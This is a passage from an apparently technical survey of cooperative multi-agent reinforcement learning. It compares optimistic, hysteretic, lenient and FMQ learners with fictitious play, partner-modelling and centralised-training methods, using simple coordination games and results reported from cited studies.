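An agent in TIMING that averages its rewards learns to avoid pressing, because when it presses, its partner usually waits. An optimistic learner gives the resulting low rewards little or no weight. It assumes that the partner caused them and will eventually do its part. It is still an independent learner and makes no estimate of what the partner will do next.

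### Remembering the best result

Lauer and Riedmiller introduced the most extreme rule, distributed Q-learning, in 2000. In the version that Matignon and colleagues give, an agent that takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and moves to s′ first computes

q = r + γ max Q(s′, u)

where the maximum runs over its own actions u. It then updates its value only upwards:

Q(s, a) ← max[Q(s, a), q]

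Values start at the lowest possible reward, because a value that starts too high never comes down. The agent also keeps its current choice in each situation until another action has a strictly higher value.

In TIMING, each agent's Q-values for waiting and pressing start at −2. The value of waiting soon rises to 0, while the value of pressing stays at −2 no matter how often the agent presses alone. The first joint press raises the value of pressing to 10 for both agents, and both prefer it from then on. The size of the penalty makes no difference, and the value does not fall if the partner later fails to press. But optimism does not make the first joint press happen any sooner.

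In CHOICE, the first success gives one agent a value of 10 for plate 1 and its partner a value of 10 for plate 2. If they later find that the opposite assignment also earns 10, neither switches, because the new action only ties with the old one. Changing policy only when a new action has a higher value therefore solves equilibrium selection.

Lauer and Riedmiller proved that distributed Q-learning finds an optimal joint policy in cooperative games with deterministic rewards and transitions. The agents must see the full state and explore enough to find the best joint actions. The method needs no partner model because it learns the highest reward that can follow an action, which depends only on the rules of the game, rather than the average reward, which also depends on the partner's behaviour. It also relies on the shared reward, which gives the partner the same reason to choose its part of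 the best joint action.

Optimism can also help in TRAVEL when the agents cannot see each other. Suppose one agent is waiting on its plate when its partner arrives, which gives them their first success. The waiting agent records a value of 10 for staying. An ordinary learner would lower this value each time it stayed and the partner didn't come, but an optimistic learner keeps the value and continues to wait.

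### Giving low rewards a smaller weight

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, uses a fast learning rate α for increases and a slow rate β for decreases:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [q − Q(s, a)] if q ≥ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [q − Q(s, a)] if q < Q(s, a)

With β = α, this is ordinary Q-learning. With β = 0, values never fall.

Take α = 0.1 and β = 0.01 in TIMING, with a partner that presses on 5% of steps. The value of pressing settles where the average increase equals the average decrease:

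0.05 × 0.1 × (10 − Q) = 0.95 × 0.01 × (Q + 2)

This gives Q ≈ 2.1 for pressing. The same calculation gives about −0.01 for waiting, so the agent presses, whereas an ordinary learner would wait. With these rates, pressing looks better once the partner presses more than about 2% of the time, compared with 14% for an ordinary learner.

No single estimate of the partner's behaviour gives both of the hysteretic rule's values, so the rule is not implicitly modelling the partner. A value of 2.1 for pressing would be correct if the partner pressed 34% of the time, but a value of −0.01 for waiting would be correct only if the partner pressed about 0.5% of the time.

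The slow rate also lets one success outweigh many failures. When agents press 5% of the time, an agent presses alone 19 times on average before its partner joins in. If a hysteretic learner's value for pressing starts at 0, those failures lower it to about −0.35, and one joint press then raises it to 0.69, so the agent presses. For an ordinary learner with a rate of 0.1, the value falls to about −1.7 and recovers only to −0.6, so the agent keeps waiting.

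However, hysteretic learners are slow to adapt when a partner stops cooperating. If a pair has learned to press and the partner then waits forever, an ordinary learner stops pressing after 18 lone attempts and a hysteretic learner after 179. A distributed Q-learner never stops. Optimism works best when the partner learns in a compatible way. Wei and Luke cite work from 2006 in which lenient learners, a related kind of optimist, easily found the best outcome with each other but had difficulty with learners that used other algorithms.

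### Becoming less optimistic with experience

Lenient learners start out optimistic and gradually shift to averaging their rewards. Early in training, the partner often chooses badly, so a low reward is weak evidence against an action. Later, the partner chooses better, so low rewards become more informative.

In the version that Palmer and colleagues use, each action in each situation has its own temperature T, which falls every time the agent takes that action. The agent always accepts an increase in value. It ignores a decrease with probability

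l(s, a) = 1 − e^(−K T(s, a))

where K is a constant. With K = 1, the agent ignores 95% of decreases when T = 3 and fewer than 10% when T = 0.1. On average, this has the same effect as a hysteretic rule whose slow rate gradually rises until it equals the fast one.

Kapetanakis and Kudenko took a different approach in 2002 with the frequency maximum Q-value method, or FMQ. It favours actions that often produce their own highest reward. Matignon and colleagues later developed a version called recursive FMQ, which gives each action the score

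E(a) = (1 − F) Q(a) + F Qmax(a)

Q(a) is the running average of action a's rewards, Qmax(a) is the highest reward the action has produced, and F estimates how often it produces that reward. A new highest reward resets F to 1. An action's score equals its maximum if it always earns that maximum, and stays close to its average if it rarely does.

### When bad luck looks like a partner's mistake

All these rules have trouble when rewards are random, because a low reward may then have nothing to do with the partner. In one variant of the climbing game, the reward when both agents choose B is 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is 7, as before, and both choosing A still earns 11. Once a distributed Q-learner has received the 14, however, it values B at 14 and A at 11, so it keeps choosing B. It ignores every 0 as if the partner had made a mistake, even when the partner also chose B. A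 joint-action learner could distinguish these cases because it observes the partner's action.

Random transitions cause the same error. Distributed Q-learning gives a move that reaches the plate one time in ten the same value as a move that always gets there.

Hysteretic learners also overrate the gamble. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, a pair that always chooses B comes to value it at about 12.7. Even so, these settings led to the best outcome in 82% of Matignon and colleagues' runs, probably because A looks best early on. Against a partner that chooses at random, the first agent values A, B and C at about 6.7, 6.1 and 4.2. Once both agents choose A, they rarely try B, so they have little chance to overrate it.

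Changing β does not remove the problem, because a β high enough for the agents to value the gamble correctly brings back relative overgeneralisation. A settled pair values the gamble below 11 only if β is above about 0.027. But at β = 0.03, the penalty of 30 lowers the first agent's value for A to about 1.3 against a random partner, below its value of 3.1 for C.

Recursive FMQ narrowly avoids this conflict. For a pair that keeps choosing B, F settles near 0.5, the average is 7 and the maximum is 14, so the score is 10.5. For a pair that reliably chooses A, the score is close to 11. A lenient learner can also correct its mistake, because its value for B falls towards 7 as it becomes less lenient about that action.

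### How the learners compare

Matignon and colleagues ran each learner 500 times on several one-step games, using the best settings they found by trial and error. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with the agents preferring a best joint action. A dash means they did not run the test.

| Learner | Penalty game, k = 0 | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing game, B/B random | Climbing game, all rewards random |
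|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 100% | 97% | 16% | – | – |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | – |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Distributed Q-learning's 7% probably comes from runs in which the agents never received the misleading reward of 14. Distributed Q-learning and recursive FMQ also worked with a constant exploration rate, whereas ordinary and hysteretic learners needed a carefully tuned schedule for reducing exploration.

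The study also tested WoLF-PHC, which changes its policy quickly when it is doing worse than its average policy and slowly when it is doing better. It solved the penalty game with k = 0 but never found the best outcome with k = −100 or in the climbing game. Varying the learning speed is therefore not enough unless the learner also discounts failed attempts.

Random rewards made coordination harder as the number of agents grew. In a penalty game for several players, the best outcome always earned 10, while a second-best outcome earned 12 or 6 with equal probability. With five agents, recursive FMQ found the best outcome in 94% of runs, hysteretic learning in 56%, ordinary Q-learning in 10% and distributed Q-learning in none. When the second-best outcome always earned 2, distributed Q-learning succeeded in every run.

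Recursive FMQ works only in one-step games, so Matignon and colleagues could not test it in games with several situations. In the earlier game with a safe route and a penalty of 100 for a mismatch, distributed and hysteretic learners reached the best outcome in every trial, while ordinary learners reached it in 6%. When the safe route gave a reward of either 14 or 0 instead of 7, distributed learners never reached the best outcome, hysteretic learners reached it in 39% of trials, and ordinary learners in 12%.

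Optimistic agents can also score poorly when penalties are unavoidable. In another test, two predators chased a randomly moving prey on a 10-by-10 grid. To capture the prey, one predator had to move onto it while the other stood beside it in support. A capture earned a reward of 10, and an unsupported attack or a collision brought a penalty of 50. Each move went as intended 80% of the time and was otherwise replaced by a random move, which could happen to be the same one.

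After training, hysteretic learners made about 40 captures and received about three penalties per 1,000 steps, while distributed Q-learners made about 25 captures and received about six penalties. By a rough calculation, the distributed learners earned 250 from captures and lost 305 to penalties, so they would have done better by never attacking. Ordinary learners received the fewest penalties but made the fewest captures.

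Poor observation can have the same effect as random rewards. In a version with four predators, each saw only roughly where the others were, so situations that looked the same could lead to different results. Distributed Q-learners failed to coordinate, while ordinary and hysteretic learners eventually made captures.

Matignon and colleagues left out lenient learners because they found them too difficult to tune. Wei and Luke later revised the method and report that their version usually requires adjusting at most one parameter. In their tests on one-step and longer games, the revised method was in the top group more often than any other learner, including hysteretic Q-learning.

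### Optimism in neural networks

Researchers later applied these rules to neural networks, which estimate Q-values in games too large for a table. The learners that did well in Omidshafiei and colleagues' target-chasing game used hysteretic rates. Palmer and colleagues tested such networks against both penalties and random rewards in a firefighting game they built, the Apprentice Firemen Game.

Each firefighter picks up an explosive device, an extinguisher or a fire blanket, corresponding to actions A, B and C in the climbing game. Two explosives give the highest reward, 0.8, but an explosive and an extinguisher give −1. With fixed rewards, hysteretic agents overcame relative overgeneralisation when β was half of α. When β was 0.9 times α, they were not optimistic enough and drifted towards both choosing fire blankets.

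In a random version, two extinguishers earned a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The agents with β at half of α now chose extinguishers more often, even though the average reward for doing so was only 0.6. Lenient agents were less prone to this, but they struggled when every reward was random and they could not see each other while choosing. They also had limited success when moving civilians blocked their paths.

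Palmer and colleagues found that if leniency fades quickly, the agents start to average their rewards while they are still failing to coordinate, and so learn to avoid explosives. If it fades slowly, they may not have settled even after 10,000 episodes. The paper's own method of discarding episodes did better, but it needed information about which piece of equipment each episode involved, so that it could keep a separate range of rewards for each piece.

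Random rewards remained difficult in later work. In *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2023) studied agents that had to transport an object together. Deep hysteretic and lenient learners did worse than agents based on a model of human memory. The model estimates an action's value from its past results, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones. Some of the memory-based agents also used hysteretic or lenient updates, so the study is not evidence against optimism in general.

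Neural networks add another problem because their estimates contain errors, and an optimistic rule quickly accepts overestimates but is slow to correct them. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2023) reports this in a cooking game, where the most optimistic hysteretic networks had the highest Q-values and the worst performance.

Zhao and colleagues' alternative changes action probabilities directly. Standard methods of this kind make an action more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. Zhao and colleagues kept only the increases. In episodes of 25 climbing games, their agents earned 275, the maximum, while three standard methods earned 150 or 175. In the penalty game with k = −100, their agents earned 250 and the standard methods earned 50.

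Zhao and colleagues also tested a task in which agents were penalized if they failed to push a box at the same time. The optimistic agents reached the best return, 1.6, while the same method without optimism earned 0. In the climbing game, two general-purpose exploration methods earned only 175, so exploring more was not enough. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that misleading random rewards can still cause their method to settle on a poor outcome.

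### What recent methods add

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives optimism a firmer theoretical basis and confines it to part of the learning process. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* treats it as a taste for risk. Instead of averaging rewards R, an agent calculates

(1/b) ln E[e^(bR)]

where E denotes an average and b sets the degree of optimism. As b approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average, and for very large b it approaches the highest possible reward. In TIMING, with b = 0.5 and a partner that presses 5% of the time, pressing is worth about 4.1 and waiting about −0.06.

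In the paper's theory, agents are optimistic about each other's actions but still average over chance events in the environment. The learning rule for separate agents does not preserve this distinction. Its derivation assumes deterministic transitions, and it applies the exponential to every reward the agent receives. With b = 0.5, the rule would assign a value of about 12.6 to the climbing game's random reward of 14 or 0, again above 11.

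In a small grid game with exact values, the optimistic agents spent most of their time at the best position, while ordinary agents stayed at a safer but worse one. The results were less clear when two agents learned from experience to balance a ball on a table. The best optimistic setting scored 169.2, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. These differences are small, given ten runs per method and standard deviations between 1.6 and 4.1.

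*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses optimism only to choose exploratory actions. Separate networks guide this exploration by tracking the highest returns, though lower returns also influence them slightly because the training targets are uncertain estimates. In the test game, the agents receive 8 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX estimated the value of the best joint action as −7.76 without optimistic exploration and 7.8 with it. Because the agents train together, this result is not evidence about fully independent learners.

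Hysteretic rates are still in use. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) includes them among its components for building a learning system and describes them as a remedy for one aspect of non-stationarity.

Slower learning in both directions does not have the same effect. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* proves that agents with constant exploration and gradual policy changes can reach an equilibrium in a broad class of games, including games with random transitions, but the equilibrium need not be the best one. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, slower policy changes made cooperation more likely under some conditions and less likely under others.

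Independent learners can find the best joint policy even in random environments if they separate the effects of chance from the effects of their partner's learning. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, proved this for agents that see the full state but not each other's actions. Their agents evaluate their current policies on a fast timescale and try new policies on a slower one. *Best Possible Q-Learning* (2023) offers another such guarantee, presented as the first, although the 2019 result appears to precede it.

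The random version of the climbing game shows why keeping policies fixed helps. Over 100 plays, the agents' average reward will usually be within about 0.7 of 7 if both always choose B, and exactly 11 if both always choose A. Each agent can therefore tell that the period of choosing A went better without knowing what its partner did.

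## What does an agent gain by predicting its partner's action?

Unlike the optimistic learners above, a joint-action learner predicts its partner's next action from a record of the actions it has seen after each step. Suppose the partner in CHOICE picks plate 1 on 70% of steps. An agent that knows only this percentage averages 7 per step by always taking plate 2, while an agent that could foresee each choice would earn 10. How much of this difference an agent can gain depends on how regular the partner's choices are and whether the partner is also making predictions.

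### Counting the partner's actions

The simplest partner model is a tally. In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1949, an agent keeps a count C(b) of how often its partner has taken each action b and turns the counts into probabilities:

Pr(b) = C(b) / Σ C(b′)

It then values each of its own actions a by weighting the joint-action values:

EV(a) = Σ Pr(b) Q(a, b)

An agent can calculate the expected value (EV) of each of its actions by averaging the payoff over the partner's possible actions, weighted by their predicted probabilities. In fictitious play, the agent knows the payoffs and always takes the action with the highest EV. The joint-action learners of Claus and Boutilier learn the payoffs from experience and use EVs in place of ordinary Q-values when they explore.

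Suppose two agents in TIMING know the payoffs, and each starts with counts of 1 press and 9 waits for the other. Each expects a press with probability 0.1, which makes pressing worth −0.8 and waiting −0.2, so both wait. If neither ever explores, the counts of waits grow and both wait forever. But if the first agent explores once, the pair escapes:

| Round | First agent's counts (presses, waits) | Second agent's counts (presses, waits) | First agent | Second agent | Reward |
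|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 9 | 1, 9 | Presses (exploring) | Waits | −2 |
| 2 | 1, 10 | 2, 9 | Waits | Presses | −2 |
| 3 | 2, 10 | 2, 10 | Presses | Presses | 10 |

After round 1, the second agent estimates an 18% (2/11) chance that the first will press, which is above the 14% threshold for pressing. So it presses in round 2, which raises the first agent's estimate to 17% (2/12). From round 3 on, each joint press raises both estimates.

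The agents escape this easily only because they have little experience. With counts of 10 presses and 90 waits, they hold the same belief of 10%, but the second agent must see six presses in a row before it responds. The first agent could deliberately press six times alone, losing 12 in reward, and two joint presses would more than make up the loss. Claus and Boutilier discuss this kind of leading, but an agent that always takes the action with the highest EV never does it, because each lone press has a lower EV than waiting at the time.

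In CHOICE, fictitious play can fail even though a collision carries no penalty. If both agents start with equal counts and take plate 1 whenever their values tie, they collide there, so each expects the other to take plate 1 again and moves to plate 2. They collide again, which makes the counts equal, and both return to plate 1. The pair earns 0 forever, while each agent's record of its partner approaches 50% for each plate. This still satisfies the standard convergence theorem for shared-reward games, which concerns the long-run frequencies. If both agents chose at random with those frequencies, neither could gain by changing alone. Claus and Boutilier therefore assume that agents break ties at random, which here gives the pair an even chance of separating at every tie.

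Convergence can also take extremely long in games with more actions. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) constructs two-agent shared-reward games with a single equilibrium, which is also the best outcome. From the worst starting point, the number of rounds fictitious play needs grows faster than exponentially with the number of actions. In the paper's example with six actions each, the positive payoffs run from 1 to 11 along a spiral through the table, and every other payoff is 0. Agents that start at 1 have to pass through every step of the spiral. If an agent keeps its current action when two are tied, they spend 1 round at the first payoff, then 2, 7, 28, 141 and 846 rounds at the next five. Each stay is longer because new observations have to outweigh everything the switching agent has counted so far. The agents first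 reach the payoff of 11 after about 4.7 million rounds.

### Why joint-action learners do little better

In the plain two-action matching experiment, joint-action learners coordinated only slightly sooner than independent learners, because both kinds base their choices on almost the same average values. Claus and Boutilier attribute the small lead to slightly larger differences between the joint-action learners' values for the two actions, which made the temperature rule favour the better action a little more strongly.

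A tally also doesn't show which plate the partner will pick on a particular step. To earn more than 7 against the partner that picks plate 1 on 70% of steps, an agent needs some clue about when the partner will pick differently, such as the partner's position, the time or a pattern in its earlier actions.

Beliefs do help an agent learn about actions it isn't taking. In the table above, the second agent began to press after just watching its partner press. An independent learner with the same starting values and a learning rate of 0.1 would have received −2 for waiting, lowered its value for waiting from −0.2 to −0.38, and kept waiting.

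This advantage disappears when the beliefs are based on long experience, as they were in the climbing game. Suppose the partner has pressed on 5% of 1,000 steps and then starts to press every time. An agent that counts all past actions needs to see 109 more presses before it presses too. An independent learner with a constant learning rate of 0.1 switches to pressing after about 11 steps, because its value for waiting soon falls below its value for pressing. An agent that counts only the last ten actions can respond after two presses. But a partner that still presses on only 5% of steps will, by chance, press at least twice in about 9% of ten-step windows, so this agent will sometimes respond when its partner's behavior hasn't changed.

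### Combining beliefs with optimism

Claus and Boutilier found a better use for the stored payoffs. A joint-action learner stuck on a poor outcome often knows that a better one exists, although its beliefs tell it not to try. They tested three exploration rules that use this knowledge:

- The optimistic rule values an action at MaxQ(a), the highest payoff it can earn with any partner action.
- The weighted optimistic rule multiplies MaxQ(a) by the probability that the partner will take the matching action.
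- The combined rule uses ρ MaxQ(a) + (1 − ρ) EV(a), where ρ is between 0 and 1. They set it to 0.5.

The test used the penalty game with k = −10, where the agents do best by matching on A or C, and B is the safe choice. Suppose an agent believes that its partner will choose A with probability 0.5, B with 0.2 and C with 0.3. The rules then give these values:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
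| Normal (EV) | 2 | 0.4 | −2 |
| Optimistic | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Weighted optimistic | 5 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Combined | 6 | 1.2 | 4 |

The optimistic rule rates A and C equally, whatever the partner has done, so two agents that follow it keep choosing between them at random. They match half the time and average about 0, less than the 2 they would earn by settling on B. The other rules can break the tie if the partner happens to have chosen one of the two actions more often than the other.

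In the experiment, agents with normal exploration sometimes reached a best equilibrium and sometimes settled on B. Agents using the optimistic rule did poorly. Those using the weighted optimistic rule or the combined rule reached a best equilibrium every time, and the combined rule also led to higher rewards during learning.

The two-plate games separate the effects of optimism and beliefs. In TIMING, the optimistic rule already favours pressing, and beliefs add nothing to that. In CHOICE, the optimistic rule values the two plates equally, and the weighted rule gives the same values as ordinary belief-weighting. The penalty game combines both difficulties, since its best actions look bad on average and there are two of them to choose between.

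This is the clearest evidence in these small games that predicting the partner helps, but the test was small, and Claus and Boutilier call it preliminary. It covers one game with one penalty, the plotted runs last no more than 60 plays, and the number of runs isn't reported. The penalty was only just large enough to matter, because B looks best against a random partner once k falls below −8. The weighted rule doesn't use the penalty, so a larger one would not change its preferences. The combined rule does use it, and with ρ = 0.5 would favour B against a random partner once k fell below −32.

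Agents can also break the tie without predicting each other's actions. Distributed Q-learning later did this in the penalty game with k = −100, solving it in every run by keeping its first successful action.

### Inferring goals and becoming predictable

Knowing a partner's goal may be more useful than knowing its next action. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) trained agents to infer each other's hidden goals. Each agent's policy is a neural network that takes the agent's own goal and a guess at its partner's goal as input. To improve the guess, the agent runs its own network from the partner's position and adjusts the guess so that the network gives a higher probability to the move the partner made.

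They tested this on a Door game with five goals behind five doors and five switches on the opposite wall. A door stays open only while an agent stands on its switch. Both agents earn 3 when either reaches its own goal and lose 0.1 for each step they take. One agent therefore has to work out which door the other wants and hold the right switch. The agents come from a pool of five and cannot see which partner they have, so they cannot rely on fixed roles.

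In the Door game, agents that inferred their partner's goal won more often on average than either agents with no partner model or agents trained to predict the partner's next action. The gain was smaller than in the study's other games. An agent has to learn both roles before it can use its own policy to model its partner, and in this game it also needed more steps to identify the goal. Across the three games, agents ended with a correct inference in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes.

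The study's coin game compares predicting actions with inferring goals more clearly. The team gained from collecting coins of either agent's assigned colour and lost from collecting a third colour. Agents trained to predict their partner's actions were correct about half the time, but they collected as many coins of the third colour as of their partner's colour. Agents that inferred their partner's colour collected noticeably more useful coins.

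These results are weaker evidence about the two-plate games, where neither agent has a hidden goal. Raileanu and colleagues' agents also take turns, so each can react to the other's last action before choosing its own.

Another approach is to make the partner easier to predict. *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Barde and colleagues, 2020) first illustrates the benefit with a synchronisation game. Two agents stand on a chain of positions and move only if both choose the same direction, losing 1 point of reward on every step until they reach the end. In a second version, the second agent chooses whether to agree or disagree with the first, and a built-in rule turns this into a direction. The pair learned much faster in the second version. But the rule in effect gives the second agent perfect knowledge of its partner's current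 choice, which no learned prediction can guarantee.

The learning method TeamReg is designed to achieve something similar gradually. Each agent learns to predict its team-mates' actions and receives a training signal that pushes its own actions towards what its team-mates predicted. The experiments added TeamReg to MADDPG, the method whose learner uses all agents' observations and actions during training. A separate test used prediction alone. The table gives average returns over ten training runs, with standard errors.

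| Task | MADDPG | With prediction | With prediction and predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents cover three landmarks | 159 ± 6 | 183 ± 10 | 216 ± 12 |
| Two linked agents bounce a ball to a target | 4.0 ± 1.6 | 3.8 ± 1.5 | 5.8 ± 1.3 |
| Two linked agents have separate landmarks | 18.1 ± 1.1 | 12.9 ± 0.9 | 8.8 ± 0.9 |
| Two predators chase a prey | 834 ± 80 | 946 ± 69 | 917 ± 90 |

Only the landmark-covering task shows a clear gain from both prediction and predictability. Roy and colleagues also report a significant improvement in the ball task, but the standard errors overlap. In the third task, the agents' interests partly conflict, and prediction lowered the return even without the requirement that agents be predictable. TeamReg also failed to help in a simulated football game, where its average return was 0.006, compared with 0.004 for MADDPG.

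Roy and colleagues suggest that predictability helps mainly before the agents have found a reward, by giving their exploration some structure. In the landmark task, the agents became harder to predict again at about the same time as their performance started to improve.

### Partner models in recent systems

Agents can learn to model their partners without a component designed for it. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents in a cooking game with partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agents had a memory and could tell the partner which of the two jobs to do, but they received no reward for predicting anything.

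Mon-Williams and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the partner's speed from the agent's memory. The classifiers became more accurate as an episode went on. They were much less accurate for agents that could not assign jobs, even though those agents had met the same variety of partners. When a partner changed halfway through an episode, agents trained for such changes reassigned the jobs and recovered. So the agents stored information about their partners mainly when they could act on it. They stored a partner's lasting ability rather than its next action, and the result comes from a single environment.

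In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) had two language-model agents do 1,000 simulated household tasks, such as moving plates to the kitchen. They tested four language models with four levels of shared information. Instructing the agents to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations. With DeepSeek V3.2, for example, the rate fell from 82.3% to 75.2% when the agents shared no information.

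Seeing what the partner was currently doing helped more than predicting its action. When agents in the same room could observe each other, DeepSeek's share of unnecessary rearrangements fell from 38.2% to 28.1%, and all four models improved on this measure. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that a wrong prediction can leave a job undone because the agent assumes its partner is handling it. Each combination had only one run, so the improvement across all four models is stronger evidence than any single difference. The agents followed a prompt and did not learn from reward, and household tasks rarely need two actions at the same instant. The result is therefore stronger evidence against forcing an agent to act on unreliable predictions than against learned partner models.

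Designers still build explicit partner models into learning systems. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) proposes an agent that learns to simulate its environment and models its team-mates' behaviour separately within that simulation, so that a change of partner need not disturb what it knows about the physical world. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, describe an agent that retrieves stored examples of other agents' behaviour to adjust its own policy. They report that it outperforms earlier methods with unfamiliar team-mates and opponents, though in tasks that involve much more than timing. In the toolkit from *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, partner models are optional and can either represent each partner separately, as in fictitious play, or predict the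 group's joint action directly.

### When the partner is learning or predicting too

Counting works well against a fixed partner. If the partner presses on 30% of steps, the agent's estimate after 100 observations is typically within about five percentage points of the true rate, which is easily accurate enough to tell that the partner is above the 14% threshold in TIMING.

When the partner is also learning, counts of its past actions become misleading, so the agent has to predict how the partner will change. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that adapt to a partner within a single episode of 100 rounds. Half of the training episodes were against another learning agent and half were against fixed policies drawn at random. The agents were not told which kind of partner they faced and had to infer its strategy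 from its actions. These agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but agents that were told the partner's identity or trained only against another learner defected.

This shows that agents can learn to recognise a partner's strategy quickly. But the agents came to cooperate because each tried to pressure the other into concessions, and agents that share a reward can't gain at each other's expense. We therefore can't infer from this result whether the same training would help in TIMING or CHOICE.

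A partner that also predicts the agent creates a further problem. The agent's best action depends on the partner's, which depends on the partner's prediction of the agent, which depends on what the partner thinks the agent predicts. Suppose two agents in CHOICE have just collided on plate 1. Each additional level of prediction reverses what an agent should do next. If it expects its partner to stay, it should move. If it expects the partner to reason the same way and move, it should stay. If it expects the partner to reason one level further and stay, it should move.

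*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language-model agents in the same game, using a reward of 5. Level-0 agents treated the partner as part of the environment, level-1 agents assumed a level-0 partner, and level-2 agents assumed a level-1 partner. Each pair started after a collision and played 15 rounds, so the maximum score was 75.

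When the agents remembered only the last round, better prediction made no difference by itself. Every pair one level apart scored 75, and every other pair scored 0. A level-1 agent scored 75 with a level-0 partner, which didn't predict, but 0 with a copy of itself, because both stayed put, each expecting the other to move. A level-0 agent and a level-2 agent also scored 0, because both moved every time.

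In another version, the agents remembered how often their partner had chosen each action. Two level-0 agents then switched back and forth together, much like the fictitious players above, and averaged only 11.67.

Mu and colleagues' remedy is an agent that estimates its partner's level from the partner's past actions. It scored at least 70 with every fixed-level partner. But two such agents scored 0 together when each always acted on its most successful estimate, because they kept changing their estimates in the same way. When they chose among the estimates at random, giving more weight to the successful ones, they averaged 68 with one round of memory and 64 with counts. Two agents with no partner model would average about 70 if they picked a new plate at random after each collision. Most of the improvement between two adaptive agents could therefore come from the randomness.

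The advantage of being one level apart was also less consistent in a game with three actions, where two actions can succeed against each choice the partner makes. With one round of memory, a level-1 agent followed by a level-2 agent averaged 46.5, while two level-1 agents averaged 54.3. Mu and colleagues also made the agents' choices more random in this test, so the third action may not be the only reason.

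In TIMING, extra levels of prediction don't change an agent's choice. The best reply to a waiting partner is to wait, so an agent that starts by expecting its partner to wait will wait at every level. Likewise, an agent that starts by expecting a press will press at every level. To stop waiting, the agents need a different starting belief, some exploration, or optimism.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats the regress mathematically. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly will come to predict well if the true explanation is among the possibilities it considers, a condition called a "grain of truth". Fictitious play violates this condition when the partner is also learning, because it assumes that the partner draws its actions from fixed probabilities. In the endless collisions in CHOICE, the partner switches plates every time,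 but the tally shows only that it uses each plate half the time. An agent that noticed the alternation could avoid the plate its partner was about to use if the partner still relied on counting, but if both agents noticed it at the same time, both would change their behaviour and their predictions would be wrong.

Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's, and model themselves as part of the world. They prove that an idealised version can make consistent predictions about other agents of the same kind. Such an agent can also treat its own choice as evidence about what a partner that reasons similarly will choose.

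Predicting the partner's action solves TIMING for two exact copies, since each can conclude that if it presses, both will press and get 10, and if it waits, both will wait and get 0. In CHOICE, each copy can conclude by the same reasoning that its partner will pick the same plate it does, so both choices are worth 0. The copies would do better to pick at random until they choose different plates, as the agents without labels do.

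## Does training the agents together, or giving them a shared signal, solve it?

A designer who trains both agents can often arrange coordination directly, without either agent having to reason about the other. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the training program has access to both agents' actions and observations while they learn. Afterwards, each agent acts alone on what it can observe. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), Amato calls this the most common type of method. Amato finds the idea "quite vague" and applies the term to any method that uses information during training that the agents lack when they act.

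### A joint table and a central critic

The simplest training program keeps one table of Q-values for joint actions. In TIMING its entries approach 10, −2, −2 and 0. The program picks the joint action with the largest value and tells each agent to do its part, which is to press. Lone attempts don't lower the value of the joint press, because they have their own entries. In CHOICE two entries tie at 10, so the program picks one and sends the agents to different plates. Neither agent needs a model of its partner during play, because training has already fixed what both will do.

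The program can also explore for both agents at once. If it picks one of the four joint actions at random on 10% of steps, the first joint press comes after 40 steps on average, compared with 400 when two waiting agents explore separately.

But a joint table grows quickly with the number of agents, and it may depend on information the agents won't have after training. Many methods therefore keep separate policies and centralise only the critic, the part of an actor-critic learner that judges how good an action was. The critic can value joint actions during training, and the agents then act without it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives MADDPG and COMA as examples.

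Agents can still learn badly from a critic that values every joint action accurately. In the climbing game, the critic may correctly value "both choose A" at 11. But each agent adjusts only its own action probabilities, and the expected payoff from A depends on what its partner usually does. If the partner chooses at random, A has the lowest expected payoff, just as it does for an independent learner.

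Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) ran the climbing game with neural networks in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using 30 training runs per method. Two methods that learned a single joint policy consistently earned 11 per step. Separate policies with a central critic often settled on 7, and only outlying runs reached 11. Another method gave every agent central information during play as well, but chose the agents' actions independently, and it always ended at 7. Bhustali and colleagues suggest that choosing the actions independently was part of the problem.

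### Dividing the team's value between agents

Value factorisation is another way to get separate policies out of joint training. The training program learns a team value built from one value per agent, in a form that lets each agent find its part of the best joint action by maximising its own value. VDN adds the agents' values:

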